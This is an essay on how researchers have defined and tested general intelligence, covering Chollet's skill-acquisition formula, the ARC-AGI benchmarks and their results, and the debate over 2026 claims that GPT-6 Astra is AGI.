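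In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton accepts that goals depend on an observer, as Loosemore argued, but still uses them to define intelligence. Sutton defines a goal-seeking system as one that people can understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The 2020 version, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, keeps this definition.

This is reasonable because observers can't choose whichever description they like and expect it to work. For example, describing a thrown stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do.

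Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the human observer with a calculation. They describe a "device" by the rules that turn its inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. The calculation begins with even odds that a system is one or the other, and then compares how well the two kinds of description predict what the system does:

P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

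In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons. If it is a device, it follows a table that gives a move for each of the 24 combinations of its last move (four possibilities) and the contents of the cell in front of it (six possibilities).

Suppose the triangle takes the only shortest route to the red balloon. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would do this one time in four. If the route depends on 6 entries in the table, and each entry could be any of four moves, a randomly filled table would produce the route once in 4⁶ = 4,096 times. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then

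(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/4,096) = 99.9%

Now suppose the triangle circles the room for 40 moves, keeping to the walls. It uses only 8 entries, so a random table would produce this walk once in 65,536 times. That is unlikely, but an agent trying to reach a balloon would have to make one mistake after another to do the same, which is far less likely. The triangle is therefore almost certainly a device. (The full method also allows for occasional mistakes and changes of goal.)

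The same reasoning explains why people disagree about thermostats. "If the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature", so neither description has much advantage. A mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

The calculation shows that an observer can identify a goal without human intelligence, but it still depends on human choices. If the researchers had included "stay next to a wall" among the possible goals, the triangle that circles the room might have counted as an agent. A program classed as a device could also contain a goal and a method of planning, which would make it an agent despite the label. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest reducing it by counting the time a program takes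 as well as its length. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that their experiments were also very small, and tries a related method in more complex environments.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes testing instead whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For example, suppose an electrician accidentally connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat will keep cooling a cold room, while a person operating the switch by hand would soon notice and turn the air conditioner off. An experimenter can run this test without first deciding what the system's goal is. The test is also close to Wang's view of intelligence, because it tests for adaptation.

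Researchers still disagree about which systems count as agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some classify thermostats as agents while others say thermostats only behave as if they were, and recommends studying such simple systems either way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and expresses doubt that anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. This is a serious problem for people who want to know what a machine is trying to do, but it matters much less to a tester who sets the task and counts the successes.

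### Two kinds of intelligence

Tintner wanted the list to define two kinds of intelligence, one for the routine problems that ordinary AI can handle and one for problems that need invention. He thought psychologists had concentrated on the routine kind, which IQ tests measure. His example of the inventive kind was writing an essay on the causes of the French Revolution.

While writing the post, Tintner concluded that generality does not separate AGI from AI. Even routine intelligence is general in people, since someone who learns to spell and solve anagrams in one language can learn to do the same in another. He then divided inventive intelligence into ordinary adaptability, such as packing a suitcase when the clothes won't fit at first, and true creativity, such as Archimedes discovering how to measure the volume of an irregular solid. But he ultimately thought that anyone capable of the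 packing is also capable of the discovery.

Wang didn't know the distinction and asked for a reference. Tintner said that psychologists called the routine kind "convergent" or "crystallised" intelligence and the inventive kind "divergent" or "fluid", and sent quotations. One described fluid intelligence as a natural ability that doesn't depend on acquired knowledge. Wang replied that if the difference was just between innate and acquired ability, there was no need for two types of intelligence, because many AGI designs, including NARS, could handle both.

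This answers the quotation better than it answers Tintner, who had originally distinguished routine from inventive problem solving. But Tintner had caused the confusion by treating two psychological distinctions as one. Convergent thinking looks for a single right answer, while divergent thinking produces many possible ones. Crystallised intelligence relies on what a person has learned, while fluid intelligence deals with unfamiliar problems. Finding the shape that completes a pattern, as many IQ tests require, needs fluid intelligence but has one right answer.

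His examples are also dated. Language models now routinely write essays on the French Revolution, so the task no longer tests for whatever Tintner thought ordinary AI lacked.

Tintner also objected that it was unwise to ignore psychology when discussing intelligence. Wang answered that nobody had proposed to ignore it, and that the question was how closely to follow it. One designer might want a machine to forget as fast as an average person, another might want it to forget in some useful way, and a third might see forgetting as a weakness and let the machine remember everything. Wang thought these choices came from different definitions of intelligence.

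### Experiment before definition

Loosemore's hostility to definitions fitted his ideas about how to build a mind. He had been arguing on SL4 for some time that intelligence is probably a product of a complex system, one whose overall behaviour nobody can work out from the rules its parts follow. In September 2005, in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005), he tried to clear up the confusion for Yudkowsky, though he had given up on giving an exact explanation in anything shorter than a book.

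The Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of square cells, is a standard example of the difficulty. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the "glider", travels diagonally across the grid for ever. Nothing in the rules is about movement, and people found the glider by running the simulation and watching. Deducing the rules from the requirement that something should travel diagonally would be much harder still.

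Loosemore thought AGI designers were attempting something like that deduction, hoping to reason from a definition of what the whole system should do to its parts. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he predicted that a logical design would run well for a while on knowledge its programmers had carefully arranged, then gradually seize up. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with a pattern made for a flat one. The first few tiles seem to fit, but the pattern can't cover the whole surface.

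In a later post to the AGI list, he imagined a mind made of units that represent concepts and constantly compete. An engineer might understand 99% of what these units do and leave out the remaining 1% as noise. But if the system depends on that 1%, the version without it will never work. The engineer can't deduce what is missing, because the missing mechanism needn't resemble its effect.

Loosemore saw three ways to proceed. Designers could build a tidy system and hope it worked, which he thought was what many AI researchers did. They could build one and then search for the missing pieces, which he thought was Goertzel's approach and might take almost forever. Or they could keep the design as close as possible to the human mind, which he recommended because evolution had already done most of the searching.

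His paper for the 2006 AGI workshop proposed a programme of "theoretical psychology", in which researchers would systematically test how different local mechanisms affect the performance of the whole system. He wanted a software environment for building and comparing many systems. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, objected that if the software was general enough to support any kind of AI, it was just another programming tool and contributed nothing towards intelligence. Wilson added that such experiments were not new, since Goertzel had long favoured something similar and Wilson himself had tried a fairly wide range of designs.

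Another common reply was that nobody can predict in general what an arbitrary program will do, yet programmers write useful software every day. Loosemore answered that his concern was more specific than the limits of mathematical proof. He argued that every serious proposal for an intelligent system contains parts that interact in the tangled ways typical of complex systems. He presented this as a risk, not a certainty, and said nobody would ever be able to work out exactly how large it was, but he thought it was so high that designers should assume the worst. He cited fifty years of disappointing AI research as evidence, but that evidence is weak because the record would look much the same if AI were simply difficult or computers were too slow.

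His programme also needs a definition, because someone who builds a thousand systems has to decide which are doing better. Loosemore prefers to stay close to human psychology, which implies that the better system is the one that works more like a person. Wang would call this a working definition, and it supports his claim that researchers who refuse to define intelligence reveal a definition by what they build.

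Loosemore went on defending the argument for years. He later cited two published versions of it, the workshop paper and *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2011), and complained that nobody could expect "a voice of sanity" to get a hearing. He doesn't seem to have published a working system or results from the large programme of experiments he had proposed.

Large language models support part of Loosemore's argument. The engineers who train them can't deduce from the training rule which abilities a network will acquire, so they find out by testing it. But they didn't have to copy the human mind or search blindly through possible mechanisms. Training automatically finds the settings for a network's parts that Loosemore thought designers couldn't deduce from the desired behaviour of the whole. The engineers needed an exact measure of success, the prediction error, before training began,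 but they didn't have to agree that it defined intelligence.

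## Peter Voss and François Chollet: the ability to learn new skills

Tintner's example of general intelligence was a robot that learns soccer and then picks up hockey in the same way. Peter Voss had already defined general intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, rather than the possession of them. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave a similar idea a mathematical form and built a test from it. There is no sign that he took the idea from Voss. He doesn't cite Voss, and he cites Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which contains a chapter by Voss, only as an example of interest in general AI.

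### Voss's definition

Voss wrote that chapter, *Essentials of General Intelligence*, in about 2002. He defined general intelligence as the basic skills a system needs to acquire knowledge and skills in many subjects. These basic skills aren't specific to any subject, and a system that has them can in principle learn anything. By this definition, a dog has some general intelligence because it can learn new skills, but a program that knows a great deal and can't learn anything new has none.

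The system has to learn autonomously, from what it senses and by exploring and experimenting. It has to learn selectively, in the service of its goals, because there is far more data than it could use. What it learns must build on what it already knows and change when its goals or surroundings change. For this it needs senses, a coherent way of storing knowledge, and a way to act. It also has to store patterns, including patterns in time, in a form that helps it generalise and form concepts. Voss first aimed to build a system with roughly the abilities of an animal.

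He therefore rejected building a mind by loading a database of facts or programming its skills by hand. Facts that a programmer types in have no connection with anything the system has sensed, and nobody can type in what it will need for an unforeseen task. Voss later told Earley Information Science that in narrow systems such as Deep Blue and GPT-3, the intelligence belongs to the programmer or data scientist who designed the approach. He admitted that making a system more general can weaken it at a specific task. Deep Blue would not have beaten Kasparov if its designers had also made it able to learn languages and direct air traffic.

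The definition gives a designer a fairly clear list of parts to build, but it includes no measurement. Voss didn't say how many subjects a system must be able to learn, or how quickly.

### Voss's companies

Voss was already advertising his company's AGI model in December 2001, although the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Peter Voss*, dates the company, Adaptive Artificial Intelligence, from 2002 to 2017. In 2008 he launched Smart Action Company to sell the technology, which automated telephone calls for businesses. He now runs Aigo.ai, whose Aigo engine has replaced thousands of call-centre agents, according to a promotional biography by The Atlas Society.

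These companies turned research on general intelligence into a commercial product, which few of the projects discussed on the lists managed. But hand-written scripts can also automate calls, so the product is little evidence that Aigo can learn arbitrary new skills. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a February announcement of a talk by Voss, described Aigo as "proto-AGI" and said its makers were upgrading it to full human-level intelligence. Voss still thinks AI needs an architecture designed for reasoning, learning and forming concepts, built around a network of knowledge that can tolerate contradictions.

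### How to buy skill

Chollet started from the problem that a machine can be skilled at a task without being good at learning. People who play chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Deep Blue could play well without being good at learning, because its programmers had built what they learned about chess into the system.

Developers can "buy" skill for a machine in two ways, the first of which is to build in knowledge. If an engineer works out the solution to an IQ-test problem and writes a program that applies it, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Voss made the same point about Deep Blue.

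The other way is to supply more data. Chollet imagined a program that stores an enormous number of video game situations, with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data, but what it learned from one game wouldn't help it with another.

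His real example was OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. OpenAI opened it to the public, and within days players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In simplified form, each task contributes

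value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in a chosen range. The full formula also allows for the chance that training leads to success.

The value is how much the tester cares about the task. The other new quantities use Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet takes the shortest program that performs the task well enough and measures each quantity as a fraction of that program's length:

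- Prior knowledge is the fraction that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies and that is new to the system. If a slow learner needs the same information three times, it counts three times.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction that nobody could derive from the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

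Generalisation difficulty is zero if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works afterwards. Chollet gives the example of a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible. This child would be badly prepared for later life, because education includes many things that are of no use when they are learned.

Suppose two programs learn the same card game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Program A's makers built in 500 of those bits, and A must receive each of the other 500 three times to learn it. Program B starts with 100 of the bits and learns each of the other 900 after receiving it once. The simplest strategy for the practice games and what each program started with together leave 200 of the bits unexplained for A and 400 for B. Both programs eventually win 80% of their games, and the tester gives the game a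 value of 1.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 2.0 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 1.0 = 0.32 |

A contest between A and B would end in a draw, but B is four times as intelligent by Chollet's formula. If A's makers double its experience and it then wins 95% of its games, it has become a better player, but its intelligence score falls to 0.95 × 0.2 ÷ 3.5 = 0.054, assuming nothing else changes.

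Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. As with Goertzel's measure, the ranking also depends on which tasks the tester includes and how much weight each one gets. Chollet accepts this and recommends using tasks that matter to people. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which is general enough for climbing mountains and playing basketball but not for living on Venus.

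The formula also leaves out computing power, which matters in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Chollet suggested that other researchers could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes the definition but doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills.

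Voss wanted designers to build in as little ready-made knowledge as possible, while Chollet thinks they should build in the basic assumptions about the world that people seem to be born with. Voss also required a system to direct its own learning towards its goals. Chollet assumes in his formula that the system is trying to do the task, and doesn't model why.

### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, a red shape might slide across the grid until it touches a blue one. The test-taker sees a new first grid and has to draw the second exactly. The original version allowed three attempts. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret.

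The test controls the quantities in the formula without calculating them. It limits experience by giving only a few examples. The tasks use only knowledge that Chollet thought people have from birth or soon after, such as the persistence of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so that people and machines can start from similar prior knowledge. Every task has its own rule, and some tasks are secret, so developers can't solve those themselves and program in the answers.

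The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they improved at almost everything else. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train a neural network during the test on the examples in each task. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were then the first general-purpose models to make large gains. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was scoring 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is a foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests and contests.

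### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, when reasoning models were starting to do well on the first version. It uses the same kind of grids, but a task may combine several rules, apply them in sequence or use shapes as symbols. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 for the first version. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored below 10%. For each task, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts.

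*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams and that the best score was 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Entries must run offline on limited hardware, so teams can't simply use the strongest commercial models.

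ARC Prize thinks developers had found a way around the design of the first two tests, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a secret test puzzle is no longer very new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives some evidence that models had been trained on many of these puzzles. The testing software supplies the grids as numbers without specifying which colour each number stands for, but Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses.

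This shows that Gemini knew the format. It doesn't show how much of its score came from practice and how much from reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Chollet had suggested something like this in 2019, when he wrote that letting the test-taker try things and receive feedback would measure intelligence more directly.

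This also brings the test closer to Voss's definition. ARC Prize lists exploration and goal-setting among the abilities it wants to measure, and Voss had asked for both.

The designers used a test based on program length to keep the games different from one another. Two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. The designers also aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

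ARC Prize scores each level by taking the typical number of actions people needed to complete it, dividing that by the number the AI used, and squaring the result. If people need 10 actions and an AI needs 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An AI that uses fewer actions than people on one level earns a little extra credit, which can make up for a slow level, but no game can score above 100%.

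ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. For many games six or more did, but a typical person might still fail several games.

At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.78% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 100% in August when it ran inside an Nvidia agent system, according to Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter.

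### Astra's two scores

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the grid, passes its moves to the game and determines what information it keeps from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes it writes. The 62.7% score therefore measures how well Astra can learn a game while also selecting what to write down. Every company's models use the same harness, so it gives the fairest comparison between them.

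The adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays with the memory its makers designed for it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | With the adapter |
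|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different settings. At the high setting, the adapter raises the score by 45 points. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score, which suggests that Astra's main difficulty in the standard test was losing track of what it had worked out.

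The adapter seems the better basis for comparing Astra with people, because people don't forget what they were thinking each time they press a key. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and now reports both scores.

With the adapter, at the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. In Chollet's terms, it needed less experience of each game than people do. ARC Prize had expected AI might need far more exploration than people, even in games it could finish.

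Astra cost more per game than the human players did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, though OpenAI's president suggested it was. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said at the launch that a perfect score on its games would not prove that a system has this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Ordinary life is much less orderly. A new employee, for example, may have to work out what the job is while colleagues disagree about it. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

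Faisal reports newer results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter and a team called Tufa Labs won the year's offline ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### When developers aim at the test

If developers prepare a system for a test by training it on thousands of similar puzzles, its score rises but its intelligence, as Chollet's formula defines it, falls. The system has more prior knowledge, and solving the test puzzles requires less generalisation. The test therefore measures intelligence in this sense only if developers haven't prepared their systems for it, and a prize of over $2 million gives them a strong reason to prepare them.

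ARC Prize found that such preparation can be narrow. It hired researchers to write harnesses after studying three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness by Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games, but this result calls for similar caution because those games are easier and anyone can study them.

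The secret games are much better protected, but secrecy only prevents developers from preparing for particular games. A company could still train a model on thousands of invented games that come without instructions. Astra's result is good evidence that it learns such games from little experience, because ARC Prize can count its actions in a new game. But the formula also includes prior knowledge, and ARC Prize can't measure how much relevant knowledge Astra had before the game began.

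*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet had raised this possibility himself in 2019, when he wrote that nobody had yet shown that scores on his test predict success at anything else. He also warned that his hopes might fail like those of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who had expected work on chess to reveal how people think in general.

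Deep Blue's victory at chess led to little outside board games. By contrast, ARC Prize observes that scores on the first two versions of ARC rose when reasoning models appeared, and those models also became much more useful for programming. But scores on many other benchmarks rose in the same period, so this doesn't show that ARC measures learning ability in particular.

The contest entries show how hard it is to separate a system's intelligence from that of its engineers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards for the two contests. For ARC-AGI-3, it forms hypotheses about a game's rules, tests them with a few moves and records which ones hold up. This is learning by almost any definition. But Frieder also had to choose the procedure, shrink a large language model to fit the permitted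 hardware, and train some versions on records of earlier attempts. Frieder attributes the scores to the combination of many such choices.

Replacing a test once developers have caught up with it restores some of the novelty, but they took about five years to catch up with the first version and about six months with the third. Another approach is to restrict what a system may know at the start. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in the first version and 7% in the second. Those scores are far below Astra's performance, but the network has little prior knowledge, and anyone can inspect that knowledge. Vakde argues that even the 2019 test remains unsolved for systems limited in this way.

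## The September 2026 claims that GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra general intelligence, but OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia both did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

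On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. His post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train the model, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) added that 400,000 more were on the way. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. That earlier announcement implies that AGI arrived before Astra.

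Neither man named a definition or a test. Brockman came closest before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test people could carry out. His own, much looser criterion was a system that can learn from its users and adapt to what they need. He thought "most people's AGI threshold" would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one.

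Two of his colleagues gave different answers within about ten days of the briefing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not quite at AGI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it had come 80% of the way. Both remarks appear in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

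### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The Society grew out of the mailing-list community. Goertzel's 2006 workshop in Bethesda led to an annual AGI conference, and the Society now runs both the conference and a journal.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights scores near 100%, such as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. The Society also lists lower scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

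The older tests ask for very different things, and for many of them there is little or no direct evidence about Astra:

| Test | What the machine has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Pass for a human in written conversation | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Results from earlier GPT models |
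| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve any problem built from the contents of a room, without knowing which problem to expect | ARC-AGI-3 is the closest equivalent |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Astra has no body and would need a robot |
| Robot student test | Attend a university and earn a degree | Exam-style scores cover only part of the work |
| Employment test | Do people's jobs acceptably | Mixed scores on tests for AI agents |
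| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to computer-generated worlds of varying difficulty | ARC-AGI-3 is the closest equivalent |
| Task duration | Finish long tasks without help | Half of all tasks that take a person 12 hours |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten varied tasks | Some evidence for one or two |

The conversation test is the easiest to settle. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who spoke to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Astra is much stronger, so it could presumably pass the test too.

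The Lovelace Test is less useful now than it was in 2001. Its inventors wanted to exclude programs that only rearrange what a programmer put in, and at the time a programmer could usually explain a program's output by reading the code. Nobody can explain a large neural network's output that way, whether the output is a brilliant story or a dull one. The test now measures how hard a system is to understand, which has little to do with its intelligence.

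The figure for task duration depends heavily on how reliable the system has to be. According to Huxiu, Astra's limit is about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. An engineer who can check the work and try again may accept the lower rate, but a hospital would not.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet in 2024. They include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize,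 and a machine must manage at least one of these to reach the required eight out of ten. Hardly any human could pass, which makes this an odd test of human-level generality. Defenders of Huang's claim accused sceptics of moving the goalposts, but Marcus and Brundage had set these tasks almost two years earlier.

OpenAI has reported some evidence for the task about proofs. Within days of the two men's statements, it disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra converted it into a form that a computer could check. But the Society warns against crediting Astra with the other model's work, because abilities that a company demonstrates with several systems don't all belong to one of them. This is the old problem of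 the hundred narrow programs bolted together. Similarly, the successes of robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs on their own benchmarks don't make Astra more general.

The Society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It found evidence that Astra has several of the abilities researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence, and said that nobody had directly tested it for others. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, went further, telling ACS (the Australian Computer Society) that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson also told ACS that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason is grounds for rejecting Brockman's claim as unsupported, but it leaves her own claim equally unsupported.

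Forrester, a consultancy, announced that AGI had arrived by its own definition. The first stage in that definition, "competent AGI", is a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Astra easily meets this standard, but a good narrow program might too. Goertzel and Pennachin had asked for almost the opposite, a system that can handle problems outside the domain its makers had in mind.

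### Most economically valuable work

Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is stricter than the employment test that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, because Nilsson required only acceptable work and measured progress by the fraction of jobs a machine could do.

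The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 do physical jobs for $40,000 a year and 40 do computer jobs for $75,000. A program that outperforms all the computer workers can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 56% of the pay. The program is AGI if "most" is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by number of jobs.

Some evidence favours Astra. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who tried it early, reported that it could work on one complicated job for days. OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. But these examples don't show that Astra outperforms people at most jobs. The benchmark scores don't show this either, because whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is superhuman depends on how skilled workers would score.

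In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test in which experienced professionals directly compare an AI's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that GDPval was missing from Astra's launch materials. Even a high score on such a test would not cover physical jobs and would mostly reflect single tasks, whereas a job also involves keeping track of many tasks for months. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco, run by an AI on its own, that lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because the AI fell behind with the rent and approved leave without thinking. The shop opened before Astra's release, so its losses are better evidence of the demands of running a business than of Astra's abilities.

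Nobody has shown that Astra is AGI by the charter's definition, and the sharp fall in its time limit at 80% reliability suggests that it isn't. OpenAI also uses a looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quoted. The case for Astra is stronger under this definition, because a system can be smarter than most people at mathematics, science and law without being reliable enough to do anybody's job.

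### A contract that depended on the word

For nearly seven years, a good deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI later wrote, in a published account of its structure, that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI and that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI itself. The clause excluding AGI was supposed to stop one company from owning a technology that OpenAI had promised to use for everybody's benefit.

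The programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the history of the clause, points out that it is difficult to sign an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI exists. Lawyers would have had much to dispute in the charter's wording. According to Huxiu, the companies added a financial trigger in 2023, which applied when OpenAI's systems could generate profits of around $100 billion.

A profit figure is much easier to check, but it depends on market conditions as well as on what the system can do. A company that alone had a system able to do half the world's office work might make $100 billion, but if five companies had identical systems and competed on price, perhaps none of them would.

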